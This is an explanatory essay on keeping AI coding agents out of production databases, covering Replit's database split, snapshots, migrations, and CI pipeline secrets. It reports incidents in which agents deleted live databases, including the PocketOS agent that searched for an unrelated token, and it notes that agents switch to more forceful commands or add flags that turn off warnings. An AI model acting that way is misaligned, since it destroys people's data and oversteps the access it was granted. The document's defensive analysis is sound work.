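
Restricting an agent's permissions removes the need to judge each command, but only if the restrictions cover every route to production. In April 2026, another agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, and the company's founder partly blamed how credentials were managed, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.

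Lemkin could not have taken away the agent's permission to change the database without stopping its work on the app, because the agent had to create tables, alter them and fill them with test records. With only one database, any login that allowed this work would also have let the agent destroy the live data.

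## Separate databases for development and production

With separate databases, the agent can change anything in the development database, which holds only test records, but its login does not give it access to the production database, where customers' data is stored.

Confining an agent's code changes to a branch does not isolate the database, because a branch separates only files. A program connects to whichever database address its environment supplies, so two branches that run with the same address work on the same data. If that address belongs to the live database, testing a draft pull request can destroy customers' records.

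In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a beginner with the username jpascucci2 described copying a deployed accounting app (Replit calls this a "remix") to build a large feature without disturbing the app's testers. The user discovered by accident that the copy had its own code but still used the original's database, so work done "almost recklessly" in the copy had been changing the live app's database for some time. This did little harm because the agent had only added to the database. When the same user had earlier tried to set up two databases by hand, the agent deleted the existing one, though it was recoverable.

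A team also can't branch and merge a database as it does code. *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production* (Longoria, 2025) explains that, unlike text files, two databases that have changed independently do not merge cleanly. Suppose the online shop copies its database on Monday and the agent restructures the copy until Thursday, while customers place 400 orders on the live site. By then, the copy has the new structure but lacks the new orders. Longoria, who works for Neon, recommends taking a snapshot of each database and then replacing production with the development version. This is quick, but it erases whatever exists only in production, so it suits sites whose live data is read-only or disposable.

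The shop needs its 400 orders, so it has to leave the live data in place and use a migration to repeat the agent's structural changes on the production database. The agent therefore still influences production through those changes, even though the databases are separate.

### How far Replit had planned the split

News reports, including Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, presented the separation as a response to the July 2025 deletion. According to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*, the feature arrived the following Monday. That was three days after Lemkin reported the loss, which is very little time to design and build a second database for every app.

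Replit was already testing separate development and production databases. Customers had been asking for them, and in the forum thread *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD* they shared workarounds, such as copying an app's code into a blank project to get a second database. In another thread, *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, someone replied that a Replit employee was testing a "dev/prod DB split" and explained how to join the beta. The reply links to a post on X from 2 July 2025, 16 days before Lemkin reported the deletion. The date comes from the post's ID, which encodes the time of posting.

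In a December 2025 post about its snapshot system, Replit wrote that it had recognised early in its agent's development, in 2024, that giving the agent direct access to code and data was risky. The agent might, for example, irreversibly drop a database.

So Replit already had the idea of separate databases before the deletion, though the deletion may well have hurried the release. This reflects well on Replit's engineering but poorly on how it sold software to beginners, since it was offering them a shared database while it knew of the risk.

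Replit announced the first version in *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases* as a beta for new apps, and promised to move existing apps automatically. It left for later resolving conflicts between the two databases' structures and copying data from one to the other. A new version of the database became the default for all new apps in December, according to Replit's *What’s new* (2025).

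### One name, two addresses

The current design relies on an *environment variable*, a named value that a program receives from the system it runs on. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that both databases use a variable named `DATABASE_URL`. The variable holds the development database's address when code runs in the project editor, the command line or the agent's sessions, and the production database's address when it runs in the published app.

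The app runs the same code in development and production. It connects to whichever database `DATABASE_URL` specifies, so neither the agent nor the user has to remember to switch databases before running a test. If the agent ran Lemkin's `npm run db:push` in a development session today, the command would alter the development database.

Replit also prevents the agent from modifying production by any other route that Replit manages. Some faults appear only with real records, so the agent can still look at live data. It does so through a *read replica*, a continuously updated copy that rejects any change, such as a command to delete customers. Recent changes can take a moment to reach the replica, so an agent that looks for an order placed seconds ago may wrongly conclude that the app failed to save it.

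The replica stops the agent from altering customers' records, but the agent can read them. The user can still change the records manually by opening the production database in Replit's database tool and turning on editing.

### Restoring lost data from snapshots

Replit's other safeguard is to keep earlier versions of the data. According to Soto, when Replit introduced this in May 2025, each checkpoint in a project's history recorded the code and a corresponding point in time for its database. Neon's storage used *copy-on-write*, which leaves the old data in place and records only later changes, so it could reproduce an earlier version of the database almost instantly without copying all of it.

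A user who wanted to inspect an earlier version of the app received a temporary database branch attached to that version's code, and could try it without affecting the current app. Rolling back made that branch the current database. It also returned the agent's memory to the same point, so that the agent would not keep working from a later version of the project.

Since the split, a checkpoint rollback has covered only the files, the development database and the agent's memory. For the production database, Replit provides *point-in-time recovery*, which lets the user restore the database as it stood at any second in the past seven days. It is on by default, but users on any plan can shorten the period to six hours or turn it off to reduce the storage they pay for. Paid plans also offer a daily backup.

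Restoring production can cause problems too. Suppose the shop publishes a faulty change at 10:00 a.m. and notices at 4:00 p.m. that the surnames are gone. Restoring the database to 9:59 a.m. recovers the surnames but removes six hours of orders. After a restore, the owner can go back further but not forward, so someone who enters 8:00 a.m. by mistake cannot then restore to 9:59. The restore also leaves the app's code unchanged, so code written for the new database structure now runs on the old one. To make them match, the owner must also roll the code back to the corresponding checkpoint and publish again.

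Snapshots work best in development, where restoring one doesn't erase customer orders placed since it was taken. An agent can try a risky restructuring there and undo it with almost no loss. In production, snapshots limit how much data is permanently lost, provided somebody notices the problem within the recovery window.

### What still reaches production

The agent's structural changes reach production when the user publishes the app, so Replit needed a way to apply them there without relying on the user to write a migration. According to Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, the company chose a deterministic method, so the same two databases always produce the same result. A program called drizzle-kit, rather than the language model, compares the development structure with the production one and generates the commands that would make them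 match. Replit first tries those commands on a temporary copy of production. The publishing screen then warns of changes that could remove data and offers to run the app on the migrated copy. Replit alters the live database only after the user approves.

The "push" commands behind the July 2025 deletion rely on the same kind of comparison. Drizzle, which makes drizzle-kit, recommends its push command only for prototypes and local development, and one of the command's options approves all data loss in advance. Replit's publishing step adds a rehearsal and a person's decision before production changes.

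Comparing two database structures shows how they differ, but not which changes caused the differences. If the agent renames the shop's "surname" column to "family_name", the comparison shows one column removed and another added. The result would be the same if the agent had deleted that column and added an unrelated one, so Drizzle-kit prompts the user to specify which happened. If the user doesn't confirm the rename, Replit drops the old column and all its data, then creates an empty new one.

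Publishing also doesn't carry over functions, triggers (commands the database runs automatically when data changes) or grants (the permissions given to particular logins). A user who has restricted a login in development must restrict it again in production.

The app's own code is a more serious gap. Once published, code that the agent wrote runs with the production `DATABASE_URL` and can change live data, as any working app must. One customer's app even runs its own migration program every time it starts in production. If the agent adds a start-up task that deletes "old" customers and gets the date wrong, the comparison won't detect the mistake because the two database structures still match. Only someone who reads the code or tests it on realistic data is likely to catch it before it goes live.

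### Replit's publishing step and a reviewed merge

A well-protected GitHub repository requires a second person to approve a change. On Replit, the user who asked the agent for the change can usually publish it too, so the agent is confined but there is no separation of duties. The database company PlanetScale offers "deploy requests", which are closer to pull requests. A colleague can review a change to the database's structure and, if the team wishes, approve it before it reaches production.

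A reviewer on GitHub sees every changed line, including the migration, but the tests have probably run on invented data. Replit's user sees the proposed changes to the database's structure, with warnings, and can try the app on a migrated copy of the real database. For a migration, the copy is arguably better evidence, because blank surnames on a customer list are easier to notice than one line in a long diff. But the preview is optional, and users will find only the faults they think to look for.

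Replit built this step for people who may not know "what a database migration even is". Such a user can confirm a rename after asking the agent to relabel surnames as family names, but other questions need more knowledge. In *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a customer reported that publishing would drop `idempotency_key`, the column that stopped the app from processing the same transaction twice, from three tables. The customer blamed Replit's outdated record of the database's structure, refused to go ahead, and was still waiting for help nine days after writing to support. A beginner might well have approved the change. The preview would probably have looked normal, because the loss matters only when someone submits the same transaction again.

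Even experienced users can be unsure how to change a production database safely. In the thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a customer who had worked with databases since 1989 could find no safe way to convert a text column that already held live data, and expected publishing to break it. Production databases were still in beta then, but the trial on a migrated copy should now expose a failed conversion. Another customer had 84 tables in development and 71 in production, managed the difference with a separate program, and had told Replit to ignore database migrations. The publishing screen still showed a prompt about the missing tables, and the customer could not tell whether pressing "Submit" would change the live database.

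Users who can't judge a warning will probably ask the agent about it. The agent can inspect both databases and may well answer correctly, but it is then reviewing its own work, and in July 2025 it was wrong about whether a rollback was possible. For a non-programmer, most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the agent out of production, because that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The approval helps mainly when the loss is visible and easy to describe.

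### Databases outside the split

These protections cover the databases that Replit manages, but a user can also connect an app to an outside database by saving its address in Secrets, Replit's store for passwords and keys. Replit doesn't supply a second copy of that database or put a read replica in front of it. If the saved address gives write access to a live database, code that the agent runs in the project can change that database. When Replit launched connectors for company data warehouses in November 2025, it acknowledged that customers had been storing warehouse credentials as secrets and teaching the agent how to connect.

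The split did not cover older copies of apps, for a different reason. Under the Neon setup, copying an app also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so the original, the copy and both published versions could all use one database. jpascucci2 had run into this problem. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion, and Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* warned owners to move off them beforehand or risk losing data permanently.

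The move also carried risks. An owner whose live records were still in the shared database had to export them, load them into the app's development database, and publish with an option that copies development data into production. The agent can change the copied records before they are published, and the option overwrites any data already in production. Replit's documentation still explains how to recognise an app whose development and production share one database, so some such apps probably remain.

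Users can also break the separation themselves. Replit displays the production address, including its password, in the database settings and tells users not to paste it into a chat. But an empty development database is a poor place to test. One customer in *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD* liked the separation but wanted real records, and another suggested having the agent write a script to download them from production. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user asked to go back to the old way. The script only needs to read, but the standard production address logs it in as the database's owner. If the user saves that address in the project for the script to use, any command the agent runs there could delete the live records.

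## Credentials an agent inherits or finds

Many credentials can end up within an agent's reach, including a production address saved for a test script. The first premise of the case for confinement is that the agent can't reach any credential that works on production.

Suppose a developer at the online shop runs an agent on a laptop. The developer *gives* the agent a credential by pasting the production database's address into the chat and asking why an order is missing. The agent *inherits* a credential when it runs commands as the person who started it. If the developer logged in to the shop's cloud account that morning, the command-line tool is still logged in, and the agent can use it without seeing a password. The agent *finds* a credential when it reads a file that happens to contain one, such as a deployment script left over from last year.

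Developers know what they have pasted into a chat and could, with some effort, list the accounts they are logged in to, but hardly anyone could list every key in every file on a laptop. The agent's pull requests don't show which of these credentials it can use. It can put the surname fix on a branch, describe the change and wait for review, even though the pasted address, the cloud login and the old key would each let it change the live database.

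### A token in an unrelated file

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, using a credential it had found. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. This required a Railway token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service, and did not know that it could also delete data.

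The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the token. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds. Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, so PocketOS lost access to those too. The newest backup it could still restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

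Railway did recover the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's own account, reports that the customer got everything back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case it loses a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and the recovery probably relied on those. The customer's own backups may also have survived, since Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. Reports that the agent destroyed the backups are therefore right that PocketOS couldn't use them that weekend, but the backups may still have been on Railway's disks.

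Both companies describe a token on the customer's machine, one valid request and an immediate deletion. Their agreement on these main facts is more convincing because each had reason to blame the other. The agent also wrote a confession, which Crane published, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the confession, like the Replit agent's, is weak evidence of what produced the command. Crane's project rules didn't prevent the deletion, just as Lemkin's hadn't in the Replit case.

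Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, a customer could limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

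A narrower token might not have protected PocketOS, though. Those limits restrict where a token works, and Crane also complained about what it can do there. If he needed to manage the live service's domains, a token limited to the production environment would have worked, but it could presumably still have deleted the production volume. He needed a token that could only change domains. The closest option Abdelwahab describes is a separate system for outside apps, in which the user grants specific permissions.

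Some later reports get the credential wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lets customers restrict a key to particular actions, so readers could conclude that PocketOS had neglected to do this. According to Crane, Railway did not offer that setting.

Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had made a similar mistake without an agent. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted one of them with the same `volumeDelete` request, but chose the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the request deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's chief executive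 told Crane that the PocketOS deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but the company's documentation described that behaviour.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests sent by programs, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Tom's Hardware read this as an admission of some responsibility. The delay works regardless of who holds the token or why they used it, which makes it a better safeguard than a warning. But it covers only volume deletions. An agent that connects to the database and deletes every table leaves the volume in place, so there is no pending deletion to cancel.

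PocketOS may also have been following most of the advice about pull requests. According to Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, Crane reviewed every line, allowed pull requests only to a development branch and kept the staging and production keys apart. These details are uncertain because Clauday is a summary site and Crane's own post mentions none of them. If they are right, PocketOS had a careful review process, but the agent could wipe the database without going through it.

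### Access that comes with the user's login

An agent that inherits access does not have to search for credentials. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had played a part in an AWS outage the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro make changes to a system. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

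Amazon published a rebuttal titled, according to GeekWire, "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and rejected AI as the cause. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions: AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. No customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson had told Reuters that the event did not affect AWS generally.

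The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false". However, in the Financial Times text quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon denies only that the second incident affected a "customer facing AWS service". There may have been an internal fault that Amazon does not count as an AWS event.

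Amazon argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool, or with none. This is a fair defence of Kiro, but it also supports the premise about credentials. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon said that the engineer in the December case had "broader permissions than expected". An overly broad role can go unnoticed for years while its owner does the same few tasks every week, until an agent using it does something the owner never would have. Amazon's remedies included a form of separation of duties, mandatory peer review for production access.

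The DataTalks.Club deletion, in February 2026, involved one person and a laptop. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. Terraform lists everything it manages in a *state file*.

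In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes adding a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. He did this to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised keeping the two apart. On the evening of 26 February he had the agent run Terraform on a new computer, forgetting that the state file was still on the old one. Without the file, Terraform had no record of the existing systems, so it began building them all again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them.

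While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file across. He did not notice the agent unpack it and replace the current one with it. The agent then failed to delete some of the duplicates individually and said it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it run. But the state file now listed the live course platform, and the command deleted its database, servers and network, along with the automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

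Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan that night, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1.9 million rows.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started the incident, but by itself it would have left Grigorev with some duplicate servers to clean up. The loss also required a login that could delete the production database, and the agent apparently used Grigorev's own. He could have refused the command, as users of confirmation prompts can, but he let it through, like most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

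### A live database used as a disposable one

In the July 2026 case, the developer gave the agent production access on purpose. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which dates the event to 28 July, quotes the start of the developer's Reddit post. The developer wrote that they tried Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and that it wiped the entire database within ten minutes.

Antipov (2026) gives the fullest technical account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report based on that post. The developer was reworking a site that compares software tools. Claude Opus 5 had a direct connection to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and permission to run commands and repair the database's structure without asking.

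The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma replays the project's migrations in a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the site's users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Two of the tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

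The agent stopped a few minutes later and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. This was more useful than the first message from Replit's agent, which had left Lemkin unsure what had happened. The site was a personal project. Backups and other sources supplied most of the missing content, but the developer still had to rebuild part of it.

A command named "diff" sounds as if it only reads, so a user watching each command could easily have approved it. A read-only login would have stopped it.

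The developer complained that weaker models had worked on the same project without wiping the database. The complaint shows that a clean record proves little when the models had the access all along, though one incident cannot show that Opus 5 is more dangerous than its predecessors. Crane made a related point about PocketOS, saying that he had paid for what he called the best model on the market and it still deleted the database.

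A project's own settings can connect an agent to production without anyone intending it. Prisma describes a case in which someone asked an agent to add a field to a database and it deleted 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, where programs look up settings such as the database address, pointed at production, and the tool didn't check for this. A developer who changes that address to production to investigate a customer's problem, and forgets to change it back, connects every later agent session to the live database.

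### How often agents reach for access nobody gave them

The PocketOS agent met an obstacle and looked for a credential. A collection of incidents doesn't show how common this is. That would require counting the times agents lacked the access a task required, then finding the share of those times in which they used a credential nobody had meant them to have.

In these incidents, agents tended to work around whatever blocked them. At DataTalks.Club, the agent could not delete some resources one at a time, so it switched to a command that deletes everything. Prisma reports that agents bypass its warnings and that the tool makes this easy. When a warning stops an unattended command, the error message names the option that turns the warning off, and an agent trying to make the command succeed will often add it.

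These agents all moved on to a more forceful command, but only the one at PocketOS needed a new credential to do it. The others already had enough access to do the damage. This suggests that inherited and given credentials cause more trouble than found ones, though a handful of cases that people chose to publicise is weak evidence.

Claude also oversteps in ordinary work, as shown by Anthropic's set of 52 real actions in which it went beyond its instructions. The set includes only actions in which Claude overstepped, so it cannot be used to estimate how rare such actions are.

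Surveys give larger numbers that are easy to misread. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey by the research firm EMA. The 65% is a share of companies, not of tasks, and a company that runs many agents needs only one bad session to be counted. If an agent oversteps with probability *q* in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance that a company sees it at least once in *n* sessions is

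1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A company would have a 65% chance of at least one overstep after about 10,500 sessions if its agent overstepped once in 10,000 sessions, or after about 105 if it overstepped once in 100. The survey result is compatible with either rate, and a team deciding how much to trust its agent would want to know which is closer. Acting out of scope can also mean something as minor as editing a file that nobody mentioned.

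Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells AI security products, so it gains from a large total, though that does not make the cases false. The more serious problem is that the count comes without the number of agents running or how long they ran, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The total could also overstate or understate how often such harm occurs, because dramatic deletions attract attention while companies have strong reasons to keep their own quiet. It does show that the incidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were not isolated.

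A team can often decide to move credentials out of an agent's reach without knowing how often agents go looking for them. PocketOS's agent had no use for the domain token, and moving it off the machine would have taken only a few minutes, so it would have been worth doing even if one agent in a million ever searched for it.

### Passwords that collect in project files

One source of credentials an agent can find is Claude Code's confirmation prompt. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", it can save the command, word for word, in a settings file in the project folder. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, gives the example of a developer who asks it to look at a staging database. The command contains the database password, so choosing that option stores the password in plain text, where later sessions can read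 it.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these files in early November 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. More than a third of the secrets open a database directly. The secrets include 379 database passwords, 23 AWS keys, and 43 logins for public servers. The owners include 63 organizations, one of which had exposed the owner password of a medical-records database.

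Apiiro's larger headline figure, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, also covers older versions of the file, settings files that teams share, and saved transcripts of agent sessions (Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 011*). The 1.1% is more informative because, unlike the 2,539, it has a single denominator.

Apiiro, which sells software security, counted a value as a secret if an AI reviewer accepted it and it either matched a known key format or sat next to the address of a public server. It did not test whether the secrets still worked, and some have surely expired. One company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key was live.

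The risk also varies from the average, with heavy users much more exposed than light users. According to Cornelißen, one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The file grows with each command that a user approves permanently, so the developers who rely on the agent most tend to accumulate the most secrets. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full command by default. Auto mode, which asks less often, should slow the accumulation, but it doesn't remove passwords already in the file.

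TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) covers an earlier scan by another security company, Lakera, which looked at published software packages instead of repositories. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the settings file, and 33 of those files (nearly 8%) held credentials. That share is about seven times Apiiro's. The two companies searched different places and may have counted different things as credentials, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for developers in general.

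The premise about credentials depends on what the agent can read, but both scans covered only publicly readable material. They missed private laptops, which probably hold more secrets than public repositories because their owners expect nobody else to look.

The leaks also weaken the advantage of starting an agent on a fresh cloud machine, because that machine downloads the repository, including any password committed to it. Claude Code tries to keep the settings file from being committed by telling Git on the user's computer to ignore it, but this has no effect on a file already in the repository and does not carry over to colleagues' computers. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file, which Apiiro takes to mean that the agent often commits the file itself. Every file with a secret was still on its repository's default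 branch when Apiiro checked, and in half of the repositories it had been there for at least 217 days.

### Putting production credentials out of reach

Running the agent on a separate machine removes the most credentials for the least effort. The machine can be a temporary one in the cloud or a virtual machine on the developer's own computer, as long as it does not share the developer's files and logins. The agent then inherits no credentials from the developer's login and cannot search the laptop for others. Grigorev's agent would have had no AWS access unless he supplied it. PocketOS's agent would probably not have found the Railway token, unless the file containing it was in the repository and was therefore copied to the new machine.

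The team also has to remove secrets from the repository and from the agent's own settings. Deleting a file is not enough, because Git keeps older versions and other people may have copied the repository. Apiiro advises changing every password and key the file has ever held before removing them from the repository, so that any surviving copies of the old ones no longer work. The project's default database address should point to a development database, so that a careless command runs there instead of in production.

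If an agent must have a credential, the team can limit what it permits. A token for managing domains should not be able to delete a disk, and a login for inspecting records should not be able to change them. If the provider sells only broad tokens, the team can keep the token where the agent cannot read it and have a person do that job. Limiting a local agent's access usually means limiting the developer's. Railway lets an administrator mark an environment as restricted, after which ordinary members can still release code to it through Git but cannot see its settings or passwords. An agent running under such a member's account would have the same limits. An administrator's agent would still inherit full access, so administrators have good reason to use a second account with fewer permissions for daily work.

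Short-lived tokens limit how long a forgotten token stays dangerous. If Crane's domain token had expired an hour after he used it, the agent could have found it but not used it. Railway's newer interface for agents uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk. Expiry does much less to limit inherited access, because an agent usually runs while its user is logged in. A login that lasted only one evening would still have covered the hour in which DataTalks.Club lost its database.

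After the deletion, Grigorev turned off Claude Code's permission to run commands or write files when it works with Terraform. The agent now drafts a plan, and he reads it and runs the commands himself. This resembles a pull request for infrastructure, with one reviewer. But the restriction is in the agent's settings rather than in AWS, so a session with different settings could restore the old access. He was also considering separate AWS accounts for development and production, which would stay separate regardless of the agent's settings.

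A team can test whether its agent is confined to pull requests by opening a command line on the agent's machine, under the agent's account, and trying to read something harmless from production with every tool and key it finds there. If any attempt succeeds, the agent has access to production, but if all of them fail, the team has ruled out only the routes it tried.

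## What a pull request can set off before and after merging

An agent that can't access a production credential can still write code that the pipeline runs with one. Pipeline jobs can start as soon as a pull request opens, and some have access to secrets the agent can't read. The second premise, that a pull request has no effect on production until someone merges it, therefore depends on what those jobs can access.

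### Jobs that run before the merge

When an agent opens a pull request for the surname fix, the test job downloads the proposed code and runs it, including any tests the agent wrote or changed. If the job's only credential is a read-only token for the repository, a badly written test can do little harm.

Suppose, though, that the agent's new test needs a database and the pipeline doesn't provide one. The shop's deployment workflow uses a repository secret called `DATABASE_URL`, so the agent copies that line into the test workflow to make the test pass. GitHub gives a repository secret to any workflow whose file includes it, and an ordinary pull request runs the agent's edited version of the file. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that an attacker with access to a repository could exploit this by editing the file, but a well-meaning agent could expose the secret in the same way. The test job then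 connects to the live database with a password the agent never sees. Like many test suites, this one begins by emptying the customers table, so the shop loses its live customer records before anyone has read the diff.

Copilot's firewall would not have helped, because it applies to the agent's own machine and the test job runs on another. In a security roadmap published in March, GitHub (2026) said that its pipeline machines could contact any internet address and that it planned to preview a firewall for them six to nine months later.

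GitHub's main protection is to make the jobs wait for approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares Copilot to an outside contributor in an open-source project. Such contributors propose changes from a *fork*, their own copy of the repository. Their code would run on the project's machines, so a maintainer may have to approve each run first. GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days, according to its *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

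The comparison is imperfect because jobs for an ordinary pull request from a fork don't receive the repository's secrets. Copilot's branch is in the repository itself, so the wait matters more for its pull requests than for a stranger's.

The jobs wait until someone with write access presses "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises that person to read the changes first, paying special attention to edits in the folder that holds the workflow files. The copied `DATABASE_URL` line would be there. But if the test job already had a live database address, the dangerous change could be in an ordinary test file. Only people with write access can start the agent, so the developer who requested the work can also start the jobs without a second person, even where merging requires one.

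In March 2026 GitHub let repository administrators turn this approval off, so that workflows run as soon as Copilot pushes. GitHub said that waiting "slows down the feedback loop" on whether Copilot's work passes the tests. The approval is still on by default, and GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or access to its Actions secrets.

Turning off the approval is reasonable if the jobs have access to nothing dangerous. An agent that has to wait until morning to learn that a test failed is much less useful, and a person who approves jobs 20 times a day will probably stop reading before approving, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts. A team that wants faster feedback should first remove production secrets from every job that an unmerged change can start.

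On GitHub, a team can keep the production password from pull request jobs by storing it in an environment that accepts jobs only from main. GitHub tightened this protection in December 2025. According to its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub had been checking the name of the proposed branch against the environment's list. It now checks a reference that identifies the run as part of a pull request, so an ordinary pull request job can't be mistaken for one from main. Some teams' jobs stopped working as a result, and GitHub advised them to add pull requests to the list. Doing so is harmless for a test environment but would remove the protection from one that holds the production password.

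The `pull_request_target` trigger is an exception. It is meant for jobs, such as labeling, that need the repository's own privileges to handle a stranger's pull request. GitHub takes the workflow file from main, so the pull request can't rewrite the job, but it also treats the run as coming from main, so an environment restricted to main will accept it. If the job then downloads and runs the proposed code, that code has all the job's privileges. GitHub (2026) traces multiple supply-chain incidents to this mistake, and in June it changed its standard download step to refuse the common forms of it. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces a default block on the trigger in public repositories. The block doesn't apply to private repositories, so companies with private code have to check their own workflows.

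Administrators can also restrict who starts a workflow, which by default is anyone with write access, and they can allow or exclude Copilot. These rules became generally available on 17 September, and according to *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026), they can now apply to a single workflow file. The shop could let only two named people start its deployment workflow and leave the tests open to everyone. It would still need the restricted environment to protect a password stored as a repository secret, because a test workflow could use that password.

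Pull requests can also trigger work outside GitHub Actions. Many hosting services build a *preview*, a temporary copy of the site, for each pull request so that reviewers can try the change in a browser. If the preview uses settings copied from production, a test order may charge a real card, and migrations that run when the preview starts may alter the live database. GitHub's approval button doesn't control a hosting service that starts its own builds, so the team has to give previews their own database and test keys for payments and email.

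Some teams now run the agent inside the pipeline. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that GitHub's version gives the agent read-only access by default and leaves writing to separate jobs with their own permissions. These protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission, or custom jobs a team adds. If the agent can use a production key held by one of those jobs, it has direct access to production, even if colleagues reviewed the workflow file before merging it.

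### A migration that empties a column

After a merge, the release job runs whatever the merged files contain, so a mistake in what the agent wrote runs on the live database.

Suppose the agent's faulty surname migration looks like this:

```
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN surname;
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD COLUMN surname varchar(100) NOT NULL DEFAULT '';
```

The reviewer sees a new file of three lines. Diffs usually show added text in green and removed text in red, so all three lines are green, even though the first one removes data. The pull request's description may include the true statement that the surname column now holds a hundred characters.

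The tests pass too, because the test job creates an empty database and runs every migration in order before adding its invented customers. The surname column is empty when the job deletes it, and the customers it adds afterwards all have surnames.

A colleague approves, the developer merges, and the release starts automatically. The job reads the production password, connects to the live database, finds that this migration has not yet run there, and runs it. The first command deletes the column that holds the surnames of all 80,000 customers. The second creates a column with the same name and fills it with blanks. Both commands succeed, so the pipeline reports a successful release, and the shop starts printing parcel labels with first names only.

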